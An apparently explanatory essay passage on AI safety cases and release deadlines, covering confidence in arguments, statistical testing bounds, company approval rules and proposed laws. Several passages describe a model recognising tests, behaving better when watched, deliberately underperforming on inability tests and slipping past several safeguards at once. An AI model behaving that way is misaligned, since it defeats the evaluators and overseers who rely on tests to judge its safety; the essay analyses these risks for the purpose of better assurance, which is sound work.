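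The rules allow engineers to leave a doubt unresolved by choice as well as by necessity, and a company in a hurry could abuse this by relabelling an unfinished check as a residual doubt. That is allowed only if the company can show that the risk is small, which may take as long as finishing the check and may sometimes be impossible. For example, Barrett and colleagues consider a doubt about whether monitoring would notice a new kind of attack within a day. To accept that doubt, somebody has to estimate how much harm the attack could do before anyone noticed, but nobody knows yet what the attack would be.

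The goal is for the safety argument to be indefeasible, which means that no credible doubt could still change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby took the idea from the philosophers who responded to Gettier. Two of them, Lehrer and Paxson, worried about unnoticed facts that would undermine a justified belief. Engineers can't check for facts they haven't noticed, so their confidence has to rest on how well they searched for doubts.

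Indefeasibility is also Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for when to stop. If the launch date arrives before the engineers meet that standard, they have not established the claim. The company may still have reasons to release the system, but those reasons don't make the safety case complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they decide about release. Larkfield's reviewers could use it to say that they had resolved eleven of fourteen doubts, and what they made of the other three.

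### Counting doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, which treats that count as a measure of confidence. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), they write it as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. They call this a Baconian probability, though it isn't a probability in the usual sense. Larkfield's case would score 11|14, which does not mean that the model is 79 per cent likely to be safe. Confidence grows as the team resolves defeaters, but the theory gives no way to measure how much.

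This suits a project still under way because it shows progress. Under Assurance 2.0, the argument remains unsupported until the team has resolved or accepted every doubt, so a director can't tell from that status how close her team is to finishing.

The count is easy to misread, though, because any one of the three open doubts may be enough to invalidate the case. And as a launch date approaches, the simplest way to get a good score is to stop looking for doubts. A team that searches for another week and finds six more goes from 11|14 to 11|20, although it now understands the system better. A team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all has a perfect 3|3.

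Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a doubt should make anyone more confident than before it came up, or only restore their earlier confidence. Either can happen, depending on the doubt. If a reviewer misread a table, correcting her only restores the earlier confidence. But if she proposed a new way to break the model and the attack failed in a fair trial, the team has learned something about the model and has reason to be more confident.

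### Putting a number on confidence

The director may still want to know how sure she can be of the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to work this out for the seven-day shutdown argument. The argument has seven components: the evidence for each of the three time limits, a side claim attached to each piece of evidence, and the side claim that there are no delays between stages. They asked how sure a developer would have to be of each component to be 95 per cent sure of the top-level claim.

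Suppose the components are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others no more or less likely. The probability that all seven hold is then the product of their separate probabilities. If each has the same probability *p*,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

A more cautious rule adds up the doubts about each component, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the developer can allow each of the seven components a doubt of only 5/7 per cent, or about 0.71 per cent. Under either rule, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component.

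Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both the product rule and the sum of doubts, but only the product rule needs it. The components are probably not independent here, because the same people may carry out detection, revision and removal on the same budget. In the extreme case where all seven components held or failed together, 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough.

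It is hard to be 99.3 per cent sure of anything in this argument. One component requires predicting that executives will take a model offline within a day when doing so costs the company money. With lower figures, of 60 to 90 per cent for the three pieces of evidence, the product rule gave about 20 per cent confidence in the whole argument and the sum of doubts gave zero. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, and one with fifty components would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

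Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each play an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning they more closely matched how often the events occurred.

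The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It put a 66 per cent probability on evaluators choosing biased tasks under pressure, and 67 per cent on developers having a disincentive to shut a model down. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence that the panel can judge how a particular company's evaluators behave.

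In work published by NASA in 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had already examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They made small changes to the inventors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results. One example, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell, concerns a system that is safe if its designers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. In another example, calculated confidence rose from 72.5 to 90.9 per cent when they split one strong sub-claim into ten.

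Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after reviewers have accepted the logic. They say nobody would accept an argument that depended on a hazard list almost certain to be incomplete, so nobody would calculate its confidence. If someone did, their current method would give 0.009 per cent. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small parts of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. This answers Graydon and Holloway's particular examples, but a better formula does not provide the proof they also asked for, from controlled experiments or historical records, that such methods work.

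Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their advice. Since December 2025 they have not recommended the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for any large argument, almost regardless of its structure. They now ask how the sub-claims support the claim above them. For example, if two kinds of evidence work in different ways, one may catch what the other misses. If one gives 95 per cent confidence, the other gives 90 per cent, and the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. If the reviewers are only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, confidence falls to about 89.5 per cent.

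That does not help the shutdown argument, because detection, revision and removal must all succeed in turn. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product rule is exactly right for it, so the requirement of about 99.3 per cent still applies.

Practitioners mostly distrust these numbers. Of the 19 whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. But words can be misunderstood too, and Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and see where more work would help. Larkfield could do that in the last week before a launch without believing the total.

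### What a deadline costs in testing

Anyone can calculate how a launch date affects some kinds of test. Suppose Larkfield's next model is too capable for an inability argument, so the company claims instead that the model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks. In each trial, a tester makes such a request, and the model fails if it gives useful help. Larkfield wants to show that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

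If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, Larkfield can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent.

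To get the bound below 1 in 10,000, Larkfield needs about 30,000 clean trials. If its staff can set up, run and read 600 a day, that takes 50 days. A seven-day window allows only 4,200 trials, which support a bound of about 1 in 1,400. The model's true rate may still be below 1 in 10,000, but Larkfield doesn't yet have the evidence to claim that. If attackers send 100,000 such requests in a year, ten would succeed at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about seventy at 1 in 1,400.

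According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for another *n* hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. By the same reasoning, after its week of testing Larkfield should expect roughly even odds of a failure within the next 4,200 requests.

Larkfield could hire more testers or use a program to read the answers, and 50 days' work might then fit into seven. But someone would have to check that the program correctly identifies useful help. Adding machines also wouldn't make the trials more varied. If Larkfield makes each of forty different requests 105 times, it has run 4,200 trials but knows little about how the model would respond to a forty-first request. Even if the model refuses all forty, treating those requests as the sample gives a bound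 of about 7 per cent.

After one failure, Larkfield would need about 47,000 trials, or 79 days of testing, to support the same claim. If it retrains the model to fix the fault, the old trials no longer count directly towards the claim, because they were run on a different model. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against reporting only that a system "passed N tests", because almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts the failures along the way. Testers also have to report that the successes were consecutive and that there were no other failures.

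The trials must also resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Attackers look for wording that works and then repeat it, rather than sending a random sample, so a low failure rate across typical requests may be a poor predictor of how often they succeed.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, as Tim might drive better with his friend's father in the car, the trials are not a fair sample of its behaviour in use, however realistic they look to the testers.

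Suppose the model recognises nine in ten trials as tests and always refuses in those. Larkfield can then learn how it behaves with real users only from the remaining tenth. The table shows the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after different amounts of testing, at 600 trials a day.

| Days of testing | Trials | No failures, all trials representative | One failure, all trials representative | No failures, nine in ten recognised |
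|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 20 |
| 7 | 4,200 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 890 | 1 in 140 |
| 14 | 8,400 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 280 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column favours Larkfield because it assumes that the testers know what share of the trials the model recognised as tests. A model's written reasoning may include a suspicion that it is being tested, but the model may also recognise a test with no mention of it in the reasoning. If the model recognises every trial, more testing of the same kind does not improve the bound.

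A model that recognises an inability test could do badly on purpose and so appear weaker than it is. One defeater in the cyber template is that a model might scheme to resist the extra training that testers use to draw out its ability. Barrett and colleagues' panel gave this a probability of 19 per cent, by far the lowest of the eight defeaters. The panel consisted of copies of a language model, so its estimate of whether a model would scheme may be unreliable.

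Realistic trials take longer to prepare because they need believable users, files and tasks. A team with seven days may prefer thousands of crude trials to a few hundred realistic ones. Its report will then have a larger *n* and a smaller bound than the better test would have given.

### What "no problem found" means

Some tests look for a dangerous fault and give only a yes-or-no result. How confident we can be that a model is safe after a clean result depends on how many such faults the test would catch and how common unsafe models were to begin with.

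Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models like Larkfield's are unsafe, and the test never raises a false alarm. A thorough test that catches 90 per cent of the unsafe models misses 10. Those 10 pass along with the 900 safe models, so about 1.1 per cent of the models that pass are unsafe. A rushed test that catches only 30 per cent misses 70, so about 7.2 per cent of the 970 models that pass are unsafe. With no test, the figure would be 10 per cent.

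The reports on the thorough test and the rushed one would both contain the sentence "no problem found". The director needs to know what share of dangerous models her test would have caught. Larkfield could estimate this by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the testers find. If the deadline leaves no time for that, she won't know whether her test was closer to the thorough one or the rushed one.

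She also needs a rough idea of what share of models are unsafe. If half were, a model that passed the thorough test would still have a 9 per cent chance of being unsafe, and one that passed the rushed test would have a 41 per cent chance. For a new kind of model, there may be no good estimate of that share.

Conversely, high confidence in software after a test may come mostly from assumptions made before it. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example with numbers they admit are "plucked from the air". Their assumptions make the software about 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, and faulty software passes the tests 33 per cent of the time. A pass therefore raises the probability that the software is correct only to 99.5 per cent. The test is weak partly because the testers have no reliable way to judge the results. When they first check that the specification is clear enough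 to test against, the share of faulty software that passes falls to 13 per cent.

### Whether tests can be enough

Testing alone cannot practically establish the most demanding safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Regulators still certify commercial aircraft, and the aircraft's safety record supports their decisions. They can do this because they also have information beyond the tests, especially about how the system works and why it should rarely fail.

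Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this a general requirement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Very high confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation, as well as testing. A large language model does not meet that requirement. Its developers design the training, but nobody fully understands the detailed workings that the training produces. An assurance case can set out the reasons a system is safe, but Bloomfield and Rushby insist that it can't create them. They think it may be infeasible to discover such reasons afterwards for AI systems.

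In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Engineers put the model inside a larger system whose safety depends on it as little as possible. For example, a power company could let Larkfield's model suggest settings and use a simple conventional program to reject any outside safe limits. This works less well against misuse, because attackers build their own systems and will leave out the safety check. Larkfield could still monitor how customers use the model, since it runs on Larkfield's own servers, but the company would then have to show that the monitoring works.

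Many claims about AI are much less ambitious than one failure in a billion hours, so behavioural tests may be enough to support them. An inability argument, for instance, does not require anyone to know why a model is weak. Barrett and colleagues thought such an argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025, whose risk they placed at the lower end of the scale. This reasoning stops applying as models become more capable.

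A developer can also reply that it can supplement tests with monitoring, limits on access, a gradual release and whatever researchers learn about the model's internal workings. Each may catch problems that the others miss, so a problem is less likely to get past all of them. But their individual chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being observed might get past several at once.

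Defenders can also point to the driving test, in which an examiner licenses a learner after watching them drive for less than an hour, without being able to see inside their head. But the examiner knows a great deal about human drivers, and there are long accident records for people who passed similar tests. An AI developer has a much shorter record, and its next model may differ from the last one in ways that the old tests did not measure.

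## The written rules on who reviews and approves an AI model

Larkfield's customers will never read its safety case, but if Larkfield publishes its approval rules, they can learn who examines the argument for a model's safety, how convincing that argument has to be, who can stop a release and whether the reviewers get a minimum amount of time. Customers can't tell from the rules whether anyone followed them for a particular model, or how thoroughly the reviewers checked the argument.

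The leading AI companies have published rules of this kind. The early ones are often vague and come with little justification. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to a minimum viable product, a first version just good enough to try out. He defends this approach because rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature and companies need something to work with now. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually settles the questions it left open.

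This may be the only practical way to start, but it makes the rules weaker promises. A company that is allowed to revise a rule when it learns something can also revise it when the rule becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

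### One model through OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough that a reader can follow a model through it. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model counts as "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and as "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

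If OpenAI wants to release a new coding model, staff first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses a request. The scores that would be worrying are set in advance. Staff give this version the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by outside evaluators or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

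If the model is rated High for cyberattacks, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. The report is close to a safety case. Staff can claim that the model refuses dangerous requests whatever the wording, that monitors catch attackers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy customers get access.

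The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes changes. Its members are supposed to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group cannot refuse a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. A board committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but nobody has to ask the board before a release.

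One argument for this arrangement is that it gives the risk an identifiable owner, as safety engineers want. A chief executive who overrules written advice can't blame anyone else. But the advisers depend on the chief executive for reappointment, and the chief executive may be the person keenest to launch. An adviser who objects in the week before a release risks her position and still can't stop it. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the rules and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

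Before recommending release, the group has to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no probability to this standard. It also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by overall judgement, informed by the test scores, so reviewers can catch a danger that the tests missed but can also explain away a bad score.

Outside review is optional at OpenAI, which brings in independent evaluators of a model's capabilities if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A tight schedule might well make outside review unfeasible.

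OpenAI sets no minimum time for testing, for the advisory group's review or for the board's. The only provision about the speed of review is a fast track that lets the advisory group deal urgently with a sudden new risk. OpenAI says it needs automated tests partly because it now releases models more often, and it plans only periodic deep dives to check that those tests still work.

### When a rival gets there first

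One clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer produces or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

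The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards protect few people once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but still inconvenience legitimate users. The conditions also stop OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company.

But small increases add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected model enables 100 successful attacks a year, and OpenAI's looser safeguards would allow five more, which may not look like a meaningful increase. If four other companies reason the same way and each allows five more, the total rises by 25, even though each company is still far more protective than the rival and can truthfully say it barely changed the overall risk.

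OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews. The framework does not require a separate announcement in those cases, so a rival's release could make a recommendation more lenient without anyone invoking the special clause.

### A standard written after the model

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

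By August 2026, OpenAI had reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical for cybersecurity. An Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, calls OpenAI's rule for ending a pause "completely circular" because OpenAI itself decides what standard is enough.

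It isn't strictly circular, because a company could write a demanding standard and then find that its model fails. The post's better point is that OpenAI never published the standard. The company could follow its procedure perfectly, with the board's committee reviewing everything, and outsiders would still not know what the model had passed. According to the post, companies should publish their criteria before deciding whether a model is Critical. A company that writes them afterwards already knows which criteria its model can meet, and may already have a launch date.

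OpenAI did tighten its rules on work before release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment". Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, but he doesn't give the pass mark.

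Such checks matter because a model can do harm before its release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this argument more than a year earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It pointed out that staff could misuse a model, thieves could steal it, or the model itself could act against its developer's wishes. A safety case approved the day before launch would come too late to address these earlier risks.

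### Who can say no at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the website LessWrong, sets out the 2025 rules of OpenAI's two main competitors. Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue goals of their own. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Like Buhl and colleagues' safety cases, it put the burden of proof on the developer, so finding no evidence of danger was not enough. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

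Google DeepMind's wording gave its committees more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the response plan, which meant they could also withhold approval. But the rule named three councils only as examples, so it is unclear which of them would have to agree. Approving the response plan is also not necessarily the same as approving the model's release.

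All these bodies, except perhaps the trust, are part of the company whose model they judge. The word "acceptable" is also no more exact than "sufficiently minimize". An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared all set conditions for halting development and deployment. All three also stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders, which commits a company to very little.

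### What the law requires

Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and the law has only partly changed this so far. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In the European Union, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the Californian law and the European code. It sets a far lower threshold of harm than OpenAI's own framework does. The harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For each model in scope, OpenAI writes a Model Report (a "transparency report" under Californian law) with the results of its risk assessment.

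OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and, more unusually, the foreseeable conditions (defeaters) under which that justification would no longer hold. Larkfield, for example, might record that its inability argument fails if somebody publishes a better way to draw out its model's skills. A reviewer could then check whether that had happened without reconstructing the whole argument.

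For models under the European rules, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially weakened. Every six months, it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can then skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The last exception spares staff from rewriting a report on a model they are about to replace. However, customers may keep using the old model, and the new release may be delayed.

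OpenAI refers readers back to its Preparedness Framework for how it decides whether to deploy a model. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for European purposes, but the same advisory group makes recommendations and the same chief executive decides. Publishing the rules makes it easier to catch the company breaking them, but doesn't change who makes the decision.

The European code also has an appendix that describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, as quoted in miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Because this is guidance about what is usually enough, a company could argue that its own case is unusual. At Larkfield's rate of 600 trials a day, 20 days would allow 12,000 trials. If the model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 4,000, which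 is higher than the 1 in 10,000 Larkfield wanted.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that audits would close the gap between published rules and actual conduct. She examines a proposal for yearly audits that would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. The company would also choose and pay its auditor, and she thinks hardly anyone is yet qualified to do the work. Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September 2026 address parts of these problems. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a way to designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

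### If the government evaluator is late

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined clause by clause. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose the findings and how it responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

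There is a serious argument for a deadline. Without one, an agency could stop a release by doing nothing, and would never have to give a reason that a court or the public could examine. Companies could not plan, and people who would benefit from the model would have to wait for officials to clear their backlog. Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in having no single government censor between a company and its release. OpenAI would also make the evaluation compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

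Khan objects that the rule would constrain companies least when the evaluator is most overloaded. Even an evaluator with enough capacity for the whole year may have too little in a busy month. Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 20 working days, and the law allows 30. If three companies submit models on the same day, the results arrive after 20, 40 and 60 working days. Two of the three companies would be allowed to release unevaluated models, although the team worked without a break and could easily have met the deadlines if the submissions had been spread over the year. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to submit when its rivals do.

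If the time allowed for testing starts when the company files a form, each day the company takes to give the evaluators working access leaves one day less for testing. The blueprint would excuse the developer whenever CAISI was late because of staff, hardware "or other constraints", and those other constraints could include delays that the developer caused. A law could avoid this by starting the testing period only when evaluators had everything they needed.

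Khan proposes either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it is late. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, but she expects CAISI to be short of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. An extension delays the model's release while the work continues, but Congress would still have to decide what happens if the work is unfinished when the extension ends.

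Anthropic published a competing scheme eight days after OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test the most capable models, and a government agency could block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

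This gives someone outside the company the power to say no, which OpenAI's scheme does not. It also makes a slow agency a bigger problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the scheme, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. An agency with the power to block might be just as slow, and companies would then press hard for a deadline like the one in OpenAI's blueprint.

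OpenAI has chosen the opposite default internally. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they halt the process that set it off. The two rules are not strictly inconsistent, because stopping a process for an afternoon is much less disruptive than holding a finished product for months. But the possible harm from a release is also larger and harder to undo.

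### Compulsory waiting

A minimum waiting period, unlike an evaluator's deadline, stops a company from acting too soon. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic itself will start with 14 days and may lengthen the wait. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), reports that regulators could extend the 60-to-90-day wait.

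| Rule | Time allowed | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety cases in Britain | Until 30 November 1995 | A platform without an accepted case must stop operating |
| OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI | A period set by law | The developer may release |
| Khan's alternative | A limited extension | Left open |
| OpenAI's rule on security alerts | 30 minutes | The process stops |
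| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | The model may help to build its successors, unless regulators extend the wait |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | The model may help to build its successors |

Amodei's main reason for the wait is to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, until people can no longer follow what is happening. The wait would also give staff time for longer safety tests and better protection. If Larkfield tested its model every day and saw no failures, 60 days would support a bound of 1 in 12,000, and 90 days would support 1 in 18,000. Either period would be enough for Larkfield's claim, but Anthropic's 14 days would not.

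A legal minimum also has an advantage over a company's own promise because it binds competitors too. A company loses nothing by testing properly to competitors that also have to wait, and its managers gain little by hurrying the reviewers, whereas a company that waits alone loses ground. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. American law would not bind Chinese companies, so if a 90-day wait set each new model back by 90 days, one delay would use up half of a six-month lead.

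Waiting alone produces no evidence. A company could comply by leaving its model untouched for 60 days, which would slow the loop without showing whether the model was safe. Unless a regulator steps in, the period is also the same whether testers find nothing or find something alarming in the first week. Somebody also has to define the forbidden use, because engineers may use the new model to fix ordinary software, some of which also trains the next model.

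The waiting period would restrict the use of a model to improve its successors, but it would also leave other dangers unaddressed. Thieves could still steal the model on the first day, and staff could still misuse it. The waiting period alone would not stop the company from selling the model either. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the reverse arrangement, in which a company holds back public release but not development and internal use. The company could then keep building on a model that nobody outside had been able to examine.

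Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants more than a delay and has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. But his proposals also go beyond the waiting period, and include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a ban on training or deploying models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

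Unlike the waiting period, which has a set length, that last proposal depends on evidence. Anthropic has applied a version of it to itself. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, a judgment the company will make itself.

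## Experiments on judgement and review under time pressure

A company that judges its own safety work usually wants a particular answer, and Clifford thought that wanting one makes an inquiry less fair. Researchers in psychology and accounting have since run experiments on questions like this and studied how people judge when they are short of time. A controlled experiment usually assigns people to conditions at random, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the conditions rather than the people. The tasks are small, though, and none described here involves an AI model.

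### Judging in a hurry

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) use "epistemic freezing" to mean settling on a judgement and becoming less aware of other explanations and of evidence against it. In three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, they measured how heavily participants relied on early information and on ethnic stereotypes, and how closely their numerical estimates stuck to a starting figure. They expected all three effects to grow under time pressure and to shrink when participants feared that someone would evaluate their judgement and find it wrong.

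A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reports three more experiments on first impressions. Some varied how much a mistake would harm the person being judged. The results strongly confirmed the researchers' hypotheses and agreed with the 1983 findings. A Larkfield reviewer who has one afternoon and reads on the first page that the model is weak might therefore give too little weight to a contrary result on page sixty.

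Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who didn't. This makes sense if people who don't expect their work to be checked settle for an early answer however long they have. If the prediction is right, a tight deadline can undo much of the benefit of making reviewers answerable for their work.

Tiredness may be easier to overcome than a lack of time. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, people who had just sat a long university examination relied more on first impressions than people who were fresh. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held participants accountable for their judgements. Perhaps a tired reviewer can make an extra effort if she knows she will have to defend her answer, but she still can't do a month's reading in a day.

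Auditors are a closer match for safety reviewers than school students are, because they check other people's claims. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, gave auditors different amounts of time for the same kind of work and found that they did it less effectively as the pressure increased. Braun (2000), in *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects*, found, as he had predicted, that auditors under pressure concentrated on documenting how often a company's accounts were wrong and paid less attention to the nature of the errors, which can point to fraud. A hurried safety reviewer might likewise check that a model failed only three trials in 4,000 and not notice that all three failures involved the same trick.

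But some experiments have found little harm. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, Robertson (2007) had 67 accounting students act as junior auditors who knew of a possible problem in the accounts. He varied the deadline pressure, the source of the information and what their senior wanted. Most of them reported the problem in every condition. This is compatible with Braun's result, because a deadline could make reviewers overlook flaws, which Braun tested, without making them hide flaws they have found, which Robertson tested. Robertson's students also had no job to lose by reporting the problem.

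The harm seems to depend on the task as well. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, a field experiment with 63 public accountants, found that time pressure and task complexity combined to make audits less effective. The accountants and their firms were not a random sample, and the researchers ran the study because earlier results conflicted. Holstrom's *Professional Skepticism and Time Pressure* cites work on both sides, including a 1997 study by Glover in which time pressure improved auditing. Time pressure could help if it makes people skip irrelevant material. That would be less useful in reviewing a new AI model, because nobody yet knows which material is irrelevant.

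First impressions may not dominate in professional work either. Pietsch and Messier (2017) cite some accounting studies in which the latest information got the most weight and others in which the earliest did, and they call for more research on how time pressure affects this. If the latest information dominates, Larkfield's reviewers are most at risk of being swayed by what they hear the day before launch.

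### Wanting a particular answer

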